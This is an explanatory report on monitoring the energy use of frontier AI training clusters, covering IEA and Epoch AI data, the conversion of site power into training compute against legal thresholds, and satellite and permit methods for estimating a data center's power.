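# Tracking and coordinating the energy use of frontier AI training clusters

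## Why electricity use reveals large AI training

A frontier training cluster is a group of AI chips on one fast network, large enough to train one of the most capable AI models of its time. The chips sit in racks inside warehouse-sized buildings. According to *AI data centers*, an open database that the research organization Epoch AI compiles from satellite images and permits, the largest sites use as much power as small cities and can go from empty land to operation in under two years.

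A large AI training cluster uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. A utility has to connect it, officials have to grant permits, and its cooling equipment is visible in satellite images. Researchers and governments use this evidence to estimate how much computing a company has in one place and to check what the company reports about it. Some would also limit the electricity AI sites can use, either by deciding which sites get scarce grid capacity or by capping their power under an international agreement.

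### Why training gathers so much power in one place

Training is one calculation spread over many chips. In simplified form, each chip processes its own part of the training data, computes how the model's billions of adjustable numbers should change, and exchanges results with the other chips before the next step can start. This exchange happens many thousands of times in a run, and any network delay leaves expensive hardware idle. Builders therefore pack the chips tightly and put as many as they can on one site. Inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, needs less coordination between chips because separate requests can go to separate sites.

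Larger single sites make it easier to train more capable models, and the record has moved quickly. Since the launch of Colossus 1, a site that Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI owns, the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months, Epoch AI estimates. It stood at about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025. (An H100-equivalent states any mix of AI chips as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing speed.)

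The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a summary of 2026 findings from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics. By 2027, a single rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the same peak demand as 65 households. The load in AI data centers also repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second. The IEA attributes such swings to both training and model use, so they are not enough on their own to identify training.

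A data center differs from a cluster. Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one AI data center if they contain specialized AI hardware, share an owner or operator, and are (as a rule of thumb) less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them. One data center can hold a training cluster, several clusters, or a training cluster alongside many inference servers.

### Power, energy and the house next door

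The IEA equates a demand of 100 megawatts (MW) with the annual electricity consumption of 100,000 households, an average of one kilowatt each. At that rate, one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, matches the consumption of a million households. A traditional data center needs 10 to 25 MW.

The same house helps to separate terms that news reports often confuse. The last column of the table applies them to Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle in Indiana, which ranks first in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) with an estimated 1,037 MW of IT power. Epoch AI calculates facility power by multiplying IT power by a ratio for peak overhead, by default about 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Amazon and 1.4 for others.

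| Term | Meaning | In a house | At New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | The part that reaches servers and network equipment | The computer on the desk | 1,037 MW of capacity |
| Facility power | IT power plus cooling, conversion losses and other overhead | The computer plus the air conditioner for its room | About 1,240 MW of capacity |
| Power capacity | The most a site can draw at one moment | What the main breaker lets through | The two figures above |
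| Power draw | What the site is using at a given moment | Whatever happens to be switched on | Anything up to about 1,240 MW |
| Energy use | Draw added up over time | The kilowatt-hours on the bill | At most about 10.9 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year |

The energy figure assumes a draw of 1.24 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year. No site runs at full power for that long, so the true number is lower. A site's power envelope is the upper limit on its power draw, whether the equipment, the grid contract or a rule sets it. A rule can set this limit well below what the equipment could draw.

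Mixing up these terms produces significant errors. To show scale, Epoch AI compares the city of San Diego's average draw of about 800 MW with New Carlisle's 1,037 MW, which is the site's maximum for its IT equipment alone.

### How much electricity, and where

The IEA estimates that data centers of all kinds used 485 TWh in 2025. Its report *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) puts their share of world electricity demand at slightly more than 1.5%. Data-center demand rose 17% in 2025 while total electricity demand rose 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, and consumption at AI-focused data centers rose by half.

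IEA figures suggest that AI-focused data centers used about three-tenths of the 485 TWh that all data centers used in 2025. The IEA projects that AI-focused data centers will use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times their 2025 level, so they must have used less than 155 TWh in 2025. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a set of IEA slides with the same title as the report, allows a more direct estimate because it has conventional data centers' use growing by 40% over the same years. Subtracting 465 TWh from the projected 2030 total of 950 TWh leaves 485 TWh of conventional use (the match with the 2025 total is a coincidence). Dividing that by 1.4 gives about 346 TWh of conventional use in 2025, which leaves roughly 139 TWh for AI, consistent with the upper limit of 155 TWh. This AI share covers everything the AI sites did that year.

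Newer projections are slightly higher. In its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, the IEA projects that data centers will use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). AI-optimized sites account for about 75% of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026).

The world's data center capacity is much larger than its average power draw. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, which draws on the same outlook, puts capacity at 120 GW. Using 485 TWh in a year works out to an average draw of only 55 GW, less than half of that. The gap is exaggerated because the capacity figure is about a year newer than the energy figure, but a gap like this is normal, so treating capacity as consumption leads to a large overestimate.

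About 80% of the world's 120 GW of data-center capacity is in China, the United States and the European Union, according to *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, TRT Haber's Turkish report on the outlook. The IEA also used satellite images to track 93 purpose-built AI sites. According to Tom's Hardware, their combined capacity has grown from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years and is expected to reach 50 GW on completion. These sites already make up roughly a seventh of that global capacity.

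AI stands out more in national electricity statistics where total demand is lower. Epoch AI (2025) calculated that 30 GW equals about 5% of the average load on the US grid, 2.5% of China's and 90% of the UK's. At those ratios, a single 1 GW site would be about 3% of British load and less than 0.2% of American load. Most of the sites that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States, where national totals show little about any one site and data from the local grid show more.

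Epoch AI estimates that the largest operating sites after New Carlisle in November 2026 were Colossus 2, at about 946 MW of IT power, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824 MW. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should overtake them all, with 2,263 MW on completion in 2028. These outside estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. They are accurate enough to establish that several sites are in the gigawatt class, but the ranking of New Carlisle above Colossus 2 is much less certain because the two estimates differ by only a tenth.

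### Why outsiders can watch computing at all

Nobody can yet reliably confirm a frontier model's properties to another party by inspecting the model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, written by a group of independent scientists, therefore argues for monitoring computing power, or "compute", for several reasons. Frontier AI requires compute, and the amount used for training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large-scale development is detectable because it fills large buildings. Chips are physical goods that a government can withhold, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Compute is also measurable, and few companies have enough of it. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

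The argument about chips applies only in part to electricity. Electricity is just as necessary, since no chip computes without power. It is arguably easier to detect, because a 100 MW load needs a substation or a power plant, whereas a smuggler can move chips in a crate. But it is harder to withhold. If a utility or a government refuses a grid connection, a developer can turn to behind-the-meter generation, in which power plants at the site supply it directly and the utility's meter does not record their output. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of onsite natural gas to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States.

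The main weakness of electricity as a stand-in for computing is that it gives only a rough measure of a training run's size. A meter gives megawatts precisely, but converting them into FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in the run, requires assumptions about the chips and how busy they are. Those assumptions go out of date as chips become more efficient. The IEA finds that energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. That figure covers the use of models rather than their training, but more efficient chips help with both, so a fixed threshold in megawatts will permit more computing each year.

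The UN Scientific Advisory Board also acknowledges that developers can rent computing in another jurisdiction, and that a tamper-detecting power meter could verify a chip's energy use over time but not what the chip was computing.

### Who wants the numbers

Grid planners have the most immediate need. They must know a site's peak power draw, where it will connect to the network, and from what date. The connection requests they receive are a poor guide. In Texas, the queue of large loads (customers big enough for special grid rules, about three-quarters of them data centers) grew from around 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026, the IEA reports. The state's record demand is 85 GW. Many of those projects will never be built, and the ones that are often request a bigger connection than they need at first and add servers gradually. What the servers compute matters to planners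 only if it makes the site's power draw fluctuate.

Ratepayers and local residents care about who pays the costs of a data center and what it is like to live near one. Of 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people, according to Kauf. Opposition blocked or delayed 20 US projects, worth $98 billion, in the second quarter of 2025 alone, according to a count cited by the IEA. The IEA does not yet find a clear relationship between data-center growth and electricity prices, Tom's Hardware reports. A site can lower everyone's bills if it uses spare capacity and covers its own costs, but it can raise them if it forces a grid upgrade and the utility spreads the cost over all customers. To tell which has happened, residents need to know the site's load, the cost of the upgrades and the terms of its contract.

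Climate policy uses data on yearly energy use and the fuel behind it. TRT Haber, citing the IEA's outlook, reports that emissions linked to data centers are on course to rise 70% by 2030. It also reports that gas supplies about 60% of data-center electricity in the United States, and coal supplies about half of the electricity for AI data centers in China. National annual totals work well for climate policy because a ton of carbon dioxide counts the same whether the server trained a model or stored photographs.

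To oversee AI, regulators, safety researchers and any future treaty inspectors want to know who controls a cluster, how much compute it has, and whether it is training a new model or serving an existing one. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the location and amount of compute, and its division between training and inference, among the things outsiders could verify today or soon. These are all facts about a specific site over a specific period of weeks.

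### Data made for other purposes

Governments and utilities designed most energy data for planners, bill-payers and climate accounting, so the figures describe data centers in general and rarely isolate training.

The most obvious obstacle is that the IEA's categories combine training AI models with running them. Its "AI-focused" data centers are sites with many servers designed for "training and running AI models". The three-tenths share worked out above is therefore an upper limit on training at those sites, and the published totals can't be used to lower it.

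A large training run is also small compared with the electricity use of all data centers. A run that drew 200 MW for 100 days would use 0.48 TWh, about a thousandth of what the world's data centers used in 2025. The IEA gives that total as "almost 500" TWh in one place and 485 TWh in another, a difference about thirty times the size of the run.

The totals are also estimates. The IEA calls data on the sector patchy and bases its model on server shipments. At the time of its report, the latest full year of reported consumption for the four largest cloud and internet companies was 2024. The agency had to derive electricity demand for one of them, Amazon Web Services, from water figures.

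Site-level estimates come closer to what oversight needs, but they have their own gaps. Epoch AI warns that its figures show a data center's power capacity, not the power it actually uses, and that a whole data center is not necessarily used for one training run. The electricity account holder also may not be the developer using the site. Epoch AI's records list SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic, a rival AI developer, as its user.

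The IEA wants technology companies to disclose their energy consumption more systematically, so that demand forecasts improve and grid investment matches what the sites will need. Such disclosure would not necessarily show how much electricity goes to training, because a company could meet the request in full without separating training from inference.

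## Converting a site's power into training compute

A site's power capacity puts a ceiling on how much training it can do in a given time, whatever its owner discloses. Researchers get the megawatt figure from cooling equipment, permits or company statements, and then work through one chain of arithmetic:

Training FLOP = facility power ÷ overhead factor ÷ power per chip × speed per chip × utilization × seconds

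Dividing facility power by the overhead factor gives IT power. Dividing IT power by the power per chip, which includes the chip's share of server and network power, gives the number of chips. Multiplying that number by the peak speed of one chip gives the most arithmetic the site could do each second. Real runs fall well short of this maximum because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Utilization is the fraction of the maximum that a run achieves. Multiplying the maximum by utilization and by the length of the run in seconds gives the run's size in FLOP.

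### A 100 MW site full of H100s

Epoch AI estimates that the 96 data centers in its database have a combined 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, which gives an overhead factor of 1.3.

Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, but the processors, memory and fans the chip needs also draw power. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a set of notes on an older dataset of chip clusters, multiplies chip power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server, which gives about 1.27 kilowatts (kW) per chip. Switches and management computers outside the servers add another 14%, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, bringing the total to 1.45 kW. This section uses a rounded figure of 1.4 kW.

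A chip's speed depends on the number format, meaning how many bits it uses for each number. Fewer bits make the arithmetic faster but less precise. In 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 100 MW ÷ 1.3 | 77 MW |
| Chips | 77 MW ÷ 1.4 kW | 55,000 |
| Maximum speed | 55,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 5.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
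| Speed in training | 35% of the maximum | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ ÷ (1.9 × 10¹⁹) | 5.3 million seconds, or about 61 days |

The 35% utilization is an assumption, and companies seldom publish the true figure for frontier runs. The run would take 85 days at 25% and 43 days at 50%. Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed and would shorten the run to 30 days at 35% utilization.

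### The same arithmetic on a known cluster

According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public, describes the first cluster at the Colossus 2 site as having about 110,000 GB200 processors and about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes that phrase to mean the power of the servers, which works out to 1.9 kW per chip. Adding the usual 14% for other IT equipment brings the total to 239 MW, or about 2.2 kW per chip.

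The division also shows whether the processors in the filing are single chips or pairs. Nvidia uses the name GB200 for a unit with two B200 chips, but people in the industry often use it for a single chip, so 110,000 GB200s could be 110,000 or 220,000 chips. If there were 220,000, each chip and its share of the server would have less than 1 kW. An AI chip of this class draws around 1 kW by itself, so there must be 110,000 chips.

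Epoch AI puts the cluster at 278,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per GB200 chip, and each chip needs roughly 1.5 times the power of an H100. The 100 MW site would hold only about 35,000 GB200s but reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 37 days instead of 61.

### How the result compares with legal thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The 100 MW site with H100s would pass the European threshold in six days and the Californian one in two months.

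The same conversion in reverse gives the power a developer needs to reach each threshold. Over 100 days, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 61 MW of facility power, and a run of 10²⁵ takes about 6 MW and about 3,300 H100s. The smaller run needs less power than a traditional data center. Epoch AI generally includes a US site in its database only if it will have roughly 100 MW of IT power when complete, about twenty times what the smaller run needs. Watching for large sites will therefore miss many of the places where someone could train a model that falls under the European rule.

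The largest sites could reach the thresholds quickly. If all of Colossus 2, with its estimated 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, worked on one run in 8-bit arithmetic at 35% utilization, it would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a day and a half. Power capacity can show that such a site is able to train a regulated model many times over, but both laws count the computing used for a particular model, which can't be determined from the site's capacity.

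### How far off the estimate can be

The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the FLOP estimate for the 100 MW site.

| Source of error | Plausible range | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead factor | 1.2 to 1.4 | From 8% more to 7% less |
| Power per H100 | 1.27 to 1.45 kW | From 10% more to 3% less |
| Chip generation | H100 or GB200 | Up to 1.6 times as much |
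| Number format | 16-bit or 8-bit | Up to twice as much |
| Utilization | 25% to 50% | From 29% less to 43% more |
| Idle capacity | Average draw at 60% to 80% of capacity | 20% to 40% less |

If all the errors ran in the same direction, the highest compute estimate would be more than ten times the lowest, though some errors will normally cancel out. Someone who knows the chip and the number format can narrow this worst-case spread to about three and a half times. Neither figure includes error in the megawatt estimate.

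The overhead factor introduces little error if the analyst uses the peak ratio rather than the annual average. Cooling uses the most power on hot days, so the peak ratio is higher. Google's average was 1.09 in 2025, while Epoch AI assumes a peak ratio of 1.2 for similar companies. Dividing a Google site's capacity by the average would give about 10% too many chips. The older cluster notes use an average of 1.14 for specialized AI facilities and make no separate allowance for equipment outside the servers. Under those assumptions, 100 MW supports 69,000 H100s rather than 55,000.

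Chip type makes a much larger difference. New Carlisle has the most power of any site that Epoch AI tracks but ranks third by computing capacity, behind Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene. It has about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, against nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. The Chinese company Huawei uses its own Ascend chips at its Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, and the estimates in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* work out to fewer than 480 per megawatt. Empty racks may explain part of that gap, since Epoch AI scales down the site's chip count to match a reported rack occupancy of about 76%. Still, an analyst who assumed that Horinger used Nvidia's latest chips would overestimate its computing capacity by a factor of about two and a half.

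Outsiders often have to guess which chips a site uses. Epoch AI looks at which chips the owner has been buying and assumes that they go into service one quarter later. It would assume Google's own chips in a Google building that opened in early 2026, and Nvidia B200s in a Microsoft building from the second quarter of 2025. This method is reasonable when a company buys mostly one kind of chip, but weaker when it buys several. Estimates of total compute differ even for well-documented sites. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives Colossus 2 as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about a third more than the figure on the site's own page.

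Nvidia's data sheets normally list speeds "with sparsity", a technique that skips some of the arithmetic, and those numbers are double what most training can use. The utilization and the chip speed must also be for the same number format. A run that achieves 40% of a chip's 16-bit speed achieves only 20% of its 8-bit speed, so multiplying the 8-bit speed by 40% doubles the compute estimate.

There is very little public evidence on utilization. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* assumes 30% in an example of a future run, slightly below the figure used here. In that example, 10 GW of facility power supports about 3.7 million GB200 chips, which complete 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. The chain above, with an overhead factor of 1.3 and 2.2 kW per chip, gives about 3.5 million chips and 4.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The results are close, but this confirms only the arithmetic,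 because both calculations use Epoch AI's assumptions.

Epoch AI says that data centers typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance. The full 20% to 40% reduction probably applies to a site's yearly total but not to a two-month training run, because a company that has reserved a cluster for the run has a strong incentive to keep it busy. Estimating the number of chips from average metered power requires an upward correction for idle capacity. If a site averages 70 MW but could draw 100 MW, dividing 70 MW by the power per chip will miss 30% of the chips.

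### More computing from the same megawatts each year

Leading AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026. The figure dates from at least 2024, when it appeared in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, so it was not newly measured for the update. It also conflicts with the doubling time of 2.7 years given beside it. Growth of 40% a year doubles efficiency in about two years, while doubling in 2.7 years requires growth of only 29% a year.

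Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does roughly three times as much computing per watt as the A100, from 2020, an improvement of about 32% a year. The older cluster notes assume 26% a year for systems several years away.

Record-setting sites provide a more recent estimate. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at one data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven months. Power has therefore grown 2.3 times a year and computing 3.3 times, so computing per watt at the record sites has risen by a factor of about 1.4 a year. This matches the 40%, but it is weaker evidence than two independent series would be, because for many sites Epoch AI calculates the computing from the power, using the efficiency of the chips it believes are there. A range of 26% to 40% seems safer than any single number.

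After five years, a 100 MW site could support 3.2 times as much computing if computing per watt grows 26% a year, and 5.4 times as much if it grows 40%. The run that took 61 days with H100s would then take 19 days at the slower rate and 11 at the faster. At the faster rate, a rule-maker would have to lower a 100 MW limit to 71 MW after one year and 51 MW after two to keep computing constant, so any agreement that limits megawatts would need a schedule for revising the limit.

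An existing site benefits from more efficient chips only when its owner installs them. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, so an old site can stay well behind the trend and then improve sharply when its chips are replaced. Progress could also slow, because some of the past improvement in chips came from moving to shorter number formats, from 32 bits down to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shorten them further.

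A power limit also doesn't restrict training time. A developer who can't use more power can train for longer, and doubling the length of a run at the same power doubles its compute. The power that frontier runs need has grown by a factor of 2.2 a year, while their compute has grown by a factor of four to five. Epoch AI attributes the difference to better hardware and longer training.

### Why a site's capacity is not a training run

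All the calculations so far are for a whole site training one model. Few sites do that for long. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor all use Colossus 2, for example. Within each company, training competes for chips with experiments and inference for customers.

The final training run accounts for less than a quarter of spending on research and development computing at each of OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*. The rest goes to experiments, dead ends and models that the companies never release. Inference for customers is an additional expense.

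At 35% utilization, the 100 MW site with H100s could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a full year. If the site were used only for research and development, in the same proportions, less than 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of that would go into a final run. But those proportions are company-wide averages and a poor guide to any single site, because a developer can run its experiments elsewhere and use one site only for a large run for two months. The site's full capacity is still useful for oversight as an upper limit on what the site alone could have trained.

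A developer could have used more training compute than one site's power allows, because one run can use several sites. Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings. Nvidia has tested a similar method between two data centers 1,000 km apart, on a model with 340 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The usual method is data parallelism, in which each site works through its own share of a batch of training data and all the sites exchange results before the next batch starts, as the chips within one cluster do.

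Whether this works over long distances depends on how long the exchange takes compared with the calculation. Epoch AI analyzed a hypothetical 10 GW run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, next to gas plants with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. Each batch would take nearly five seconds to process. Light would take about 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 km of fiber, but sending the data would take longer because the model has 72 trillion parameters. With links of six million gigabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, an exchange would take about 220 milliseconds and lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days.

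Epoch AI estimates the cost of the network at $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. It bases its case on paper calculations and acknowledges that more links mean more points of failure and harder engineering. It expected companies to prefer single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to spread a run over several only beyond 10 GW. The New Carlisle site has already passed a gigawatt. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Microsoft, Google and others are building gigawatt-scale data centers with links between them. These links would let the data centers share a run whether or not they need to.

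When a training run is spread across several sites, one site's power capacity no longer indicates the model's total training compute, but the sites themselves remain visible. The smallest in Epoch AI's example draws 300 MW. The sites also need dedicated fiber, because an ordinary business internet connection could transmit updates quickly enough only for a very small model. An analyst can add up the capacity of all the sites a developer owns or rents and treat the total as the upper limit on the run's power. This works only if the analyst knows who uses each site, and rental deals are often secret.

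Newer training methods make it harder to add up training compute across sites. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. Generating the attempts is much like inference, so a developer can spread it across more and smaller sites. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, concludes that governments should still be able to track who is training frontier models, but that a shift toward reinforcement learning could make this harder.

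## Estimating a site's power from outside

Operators often don't disclose a site's power figures, so the conversion to FLOP usually starts from an outside estimate. Epoch AI makes such estimates for its database of AI data centers, which it launched in 2025 as the Frontier Data Centers Hub. Its analysts locate a site, count the cooling units outside the buildings, calculate how much heat those units can remove, and check the answer against permits and company statements. The method works because chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, which has to be removed from the building.

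### Finding the site

Most sites first turn up in company announcements, news stories, social media posts or other databases, often with only a rough location. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts searched satellite images of the county, found large buildings on freshly cleared land, and recognized the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. The analysts also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio.

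Permit records are another starting point. In *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, describes a search that took three people most of a summer. They went through state air permits because virtually all data centers have diesel backup generators and often need a permit to run them. The Texas database held 312 pages on OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, under the name Longhorn Data Center. Cleanview also used investor presentations, which often give the megawatts and timing of each phase, and local news reports on zoning applications.

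Developers often work through holding companies for as long as they can, as Meta did with Wildcat LLC, so a search for the developer's name will miss these projects. Searching for permits that cover large groups of generators can still find them, although the analyst may not learn whose site it is until later.

Satellite images then confirm that a building is a data center. Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators alongside it, and a substation nearby. In China, substations are often indoors, but the power lines coming out of them are still visible.

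### Reading the cooling equipment

A rack of AI chips can use more than 100 kW, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans and air conditioners can't remove that much heat. Instead, liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it out of the server rooms. Equipment outside then releases the heat in one of two common ways:

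- **Air-cooled chillers** are large refrigeration units that draw outside air over their coils. From above, they look like long boxes covered in fans. Those at Stargate Abilene have 24 fans each.
- **Cooling towers** evaporate water to carry away heat that a separate, water-cooled chiller has extracted. They have fewer and much larger fans.

Counting the fans takes images with a resolution of 30 cm per pixel or better. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are too coarse for this, though they can show land clearing and new buildings.

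Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to model how much heat a unit can remove, based on its visible features. For a chiller, the main feature is the number of fans. Cooling towers have a separate model, and using the wrong model can ruin an estimate. When Epoch AI applied the tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. A mix-up that produced a more plausible number would be harder to catch.

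Some buildings have no visible equipment that the model can use. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks use more power.

### A worked example in Omaha

One formula converts cooling capacity into IT power:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

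The cooling overhead exists because cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, so cooling capacity should fall between IT power and facility power.

Epoch AI demonstrates the first step on one building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. An aerial image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across, from which the model estimates 210.5 MW of cooling capacity. A permit lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute equals one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts of heat.

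| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling capacity from the image | 7 towers × about 30 MW | 210.5 MW |
| Cooling capacity from the permit | 144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts | 211.7 MW |
| IT power if the building needed all its cooling | 210.5 MW ÷ 1.0 to 1.2 | 175 to 210 MW |
| IT power per building in the Hub | Epoch AI's published estimate | 79 MW |
| Facility power per building | 79 MW × 1.2 | 95 MW |

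The image and the permit agree to within 1%, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates only 79 MW of IT power for each building. At that figure, the towers could remove more than twice as much heat as the building produces. Google may have installed spare towers, or sized the towers for hot, humid days when evaporation works less well. The permit confirms only that the size and number of fans predict cooling capacity. Taking the 210.5 MW as the building's IT power would give 2.7 times Epoch AI's estimate.

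### Permits, substations and company statements

An air permit usually lists the number of backup generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough generators to cover the site's peak demand, so multiplying the two gives a second estimate of facility power. This method is becoming less reliable because the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup than they need at full load. Gas turbines need air permits too, and the applications can include blueprints and the planned number of buildings. Developers may later change these plans, so a recent image is a better guide to what is on the site.

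Epoch AI compared six sources on facility power for Stargate Abilene, including reported figures, the cooling model and a calculation from the number of chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The capacity of the site's substations broadly supports that figure. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists a 200 MW substation and a 1 GW substation. Together they can supply 1,200 MW, and eight buildings at 147 MW each would need 1,176 MW.

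A substation is a less informative guide to a site's power partway through construction. Its rating limits only what the site can draw from the grid, so on-site generation can raise the site's power capacity above that rating. Epoch AI judged the 200 MW substation sufficient for the first two buildings, though they would need 294 MW at full load (147 MW each). Gas turbines on the site could have supplied the rest.

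Company statements can be precise. In September 2026, Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, told investors that it had delivered 618 MW across six of the eight buildings. That is 103 MW per building, the same IT power that the developer, Crusoe, had already reported. Because both companies are part of the project, the match shows only that their figures are consistent.

When the type and number of chips at a site are known, Epoch AI trusts a power estimate based on them more than one based on the cooling equipment, but information about the chips is harder to get.

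### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value in 80% of cases. For an estimate of 100 MW, that means an 80% chance that the true value is between 71 and 140 MW.

The cooling model alone could be further off. Product specifications suggest a unit's real capacity may be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on operating conditions. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as IT power calculated from a chip count, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure.

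The error range shows how well the model fits known sites more than how well it would do on a new one, because Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data. The largest error was bigger before that tuning. Sites with good reference data are also likely to be the best documented. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method lacks detailed instructions for reading the images, so outsiders may also struggle to repeat the work.

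### How much of the world the Hub covers

The Hub began with 13 US sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44% of capacity. The latest version has 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. Colossus 2 now ranks first, at 1,246 MW, ahead of New Carlisle.

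Epoch AI estimated the Hub's share at 46% on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. It divides the sites' computing capacity by a world total from its database of chip sales, so errors in either figure affect the result. The 13 sites added since September raised the share by only two percentage points, partly because the world total keeps growing.

The Hub's coverage is also uneven. Globaia's *The Build-out* reports that only three of the 86 sites in the September version were in China, and attributes this to the limits of open sources rather than to where companies are building. Chinese computing capacity could therefore be much larger than the Hub's entries suggest. The Hub also leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, and Epoch AI warns that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to significant computing capacity.

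### What the images leave out

The outside of a building shows little about which chips are inside. Epoch AI estimates that each of the first three buildings in Omaha has 79 MW of IT power, but that the first has 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third has 111,000. The difference comes from assumptions about which generation of Google chips was available when each building opened.

Ordinary images can sometimes show that a building is in use. At Huawei's Horinger site, Epoch AI looked for water vapor above the cooling towers, cars parked outside, and colored smears on the tower fans, a sign that the blades were turning when the satellite passed. These clues show that the cooling is running but not how heavily the chips are being used. The 1,246 MW figure for Colossus 2 is its capacity, although the Hub's summary describes the site as "drawing" that much.

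Images can't show what the chips are computing or for whom. Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind as only a speculative user of the Omaha site. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) goes further and says satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Epoch AI's work suggests this is too pessimistic for large sites. At Horinger, Epoch AI found enough cooling for AI in two zones but not in a third. This is still an inference from heat density, and other dense computing would look similar.

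### Thermal imaging

A thermal camera records surface temperatures, which help show whether installed equipment is running. In December 2025, SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal satellite images, released an image of a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 m per pixel. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* gives the site's power as 700 MW. SatVu says the image shows which chillers and transformers were active and which were dormant, but it published no meter readings to confirm this.

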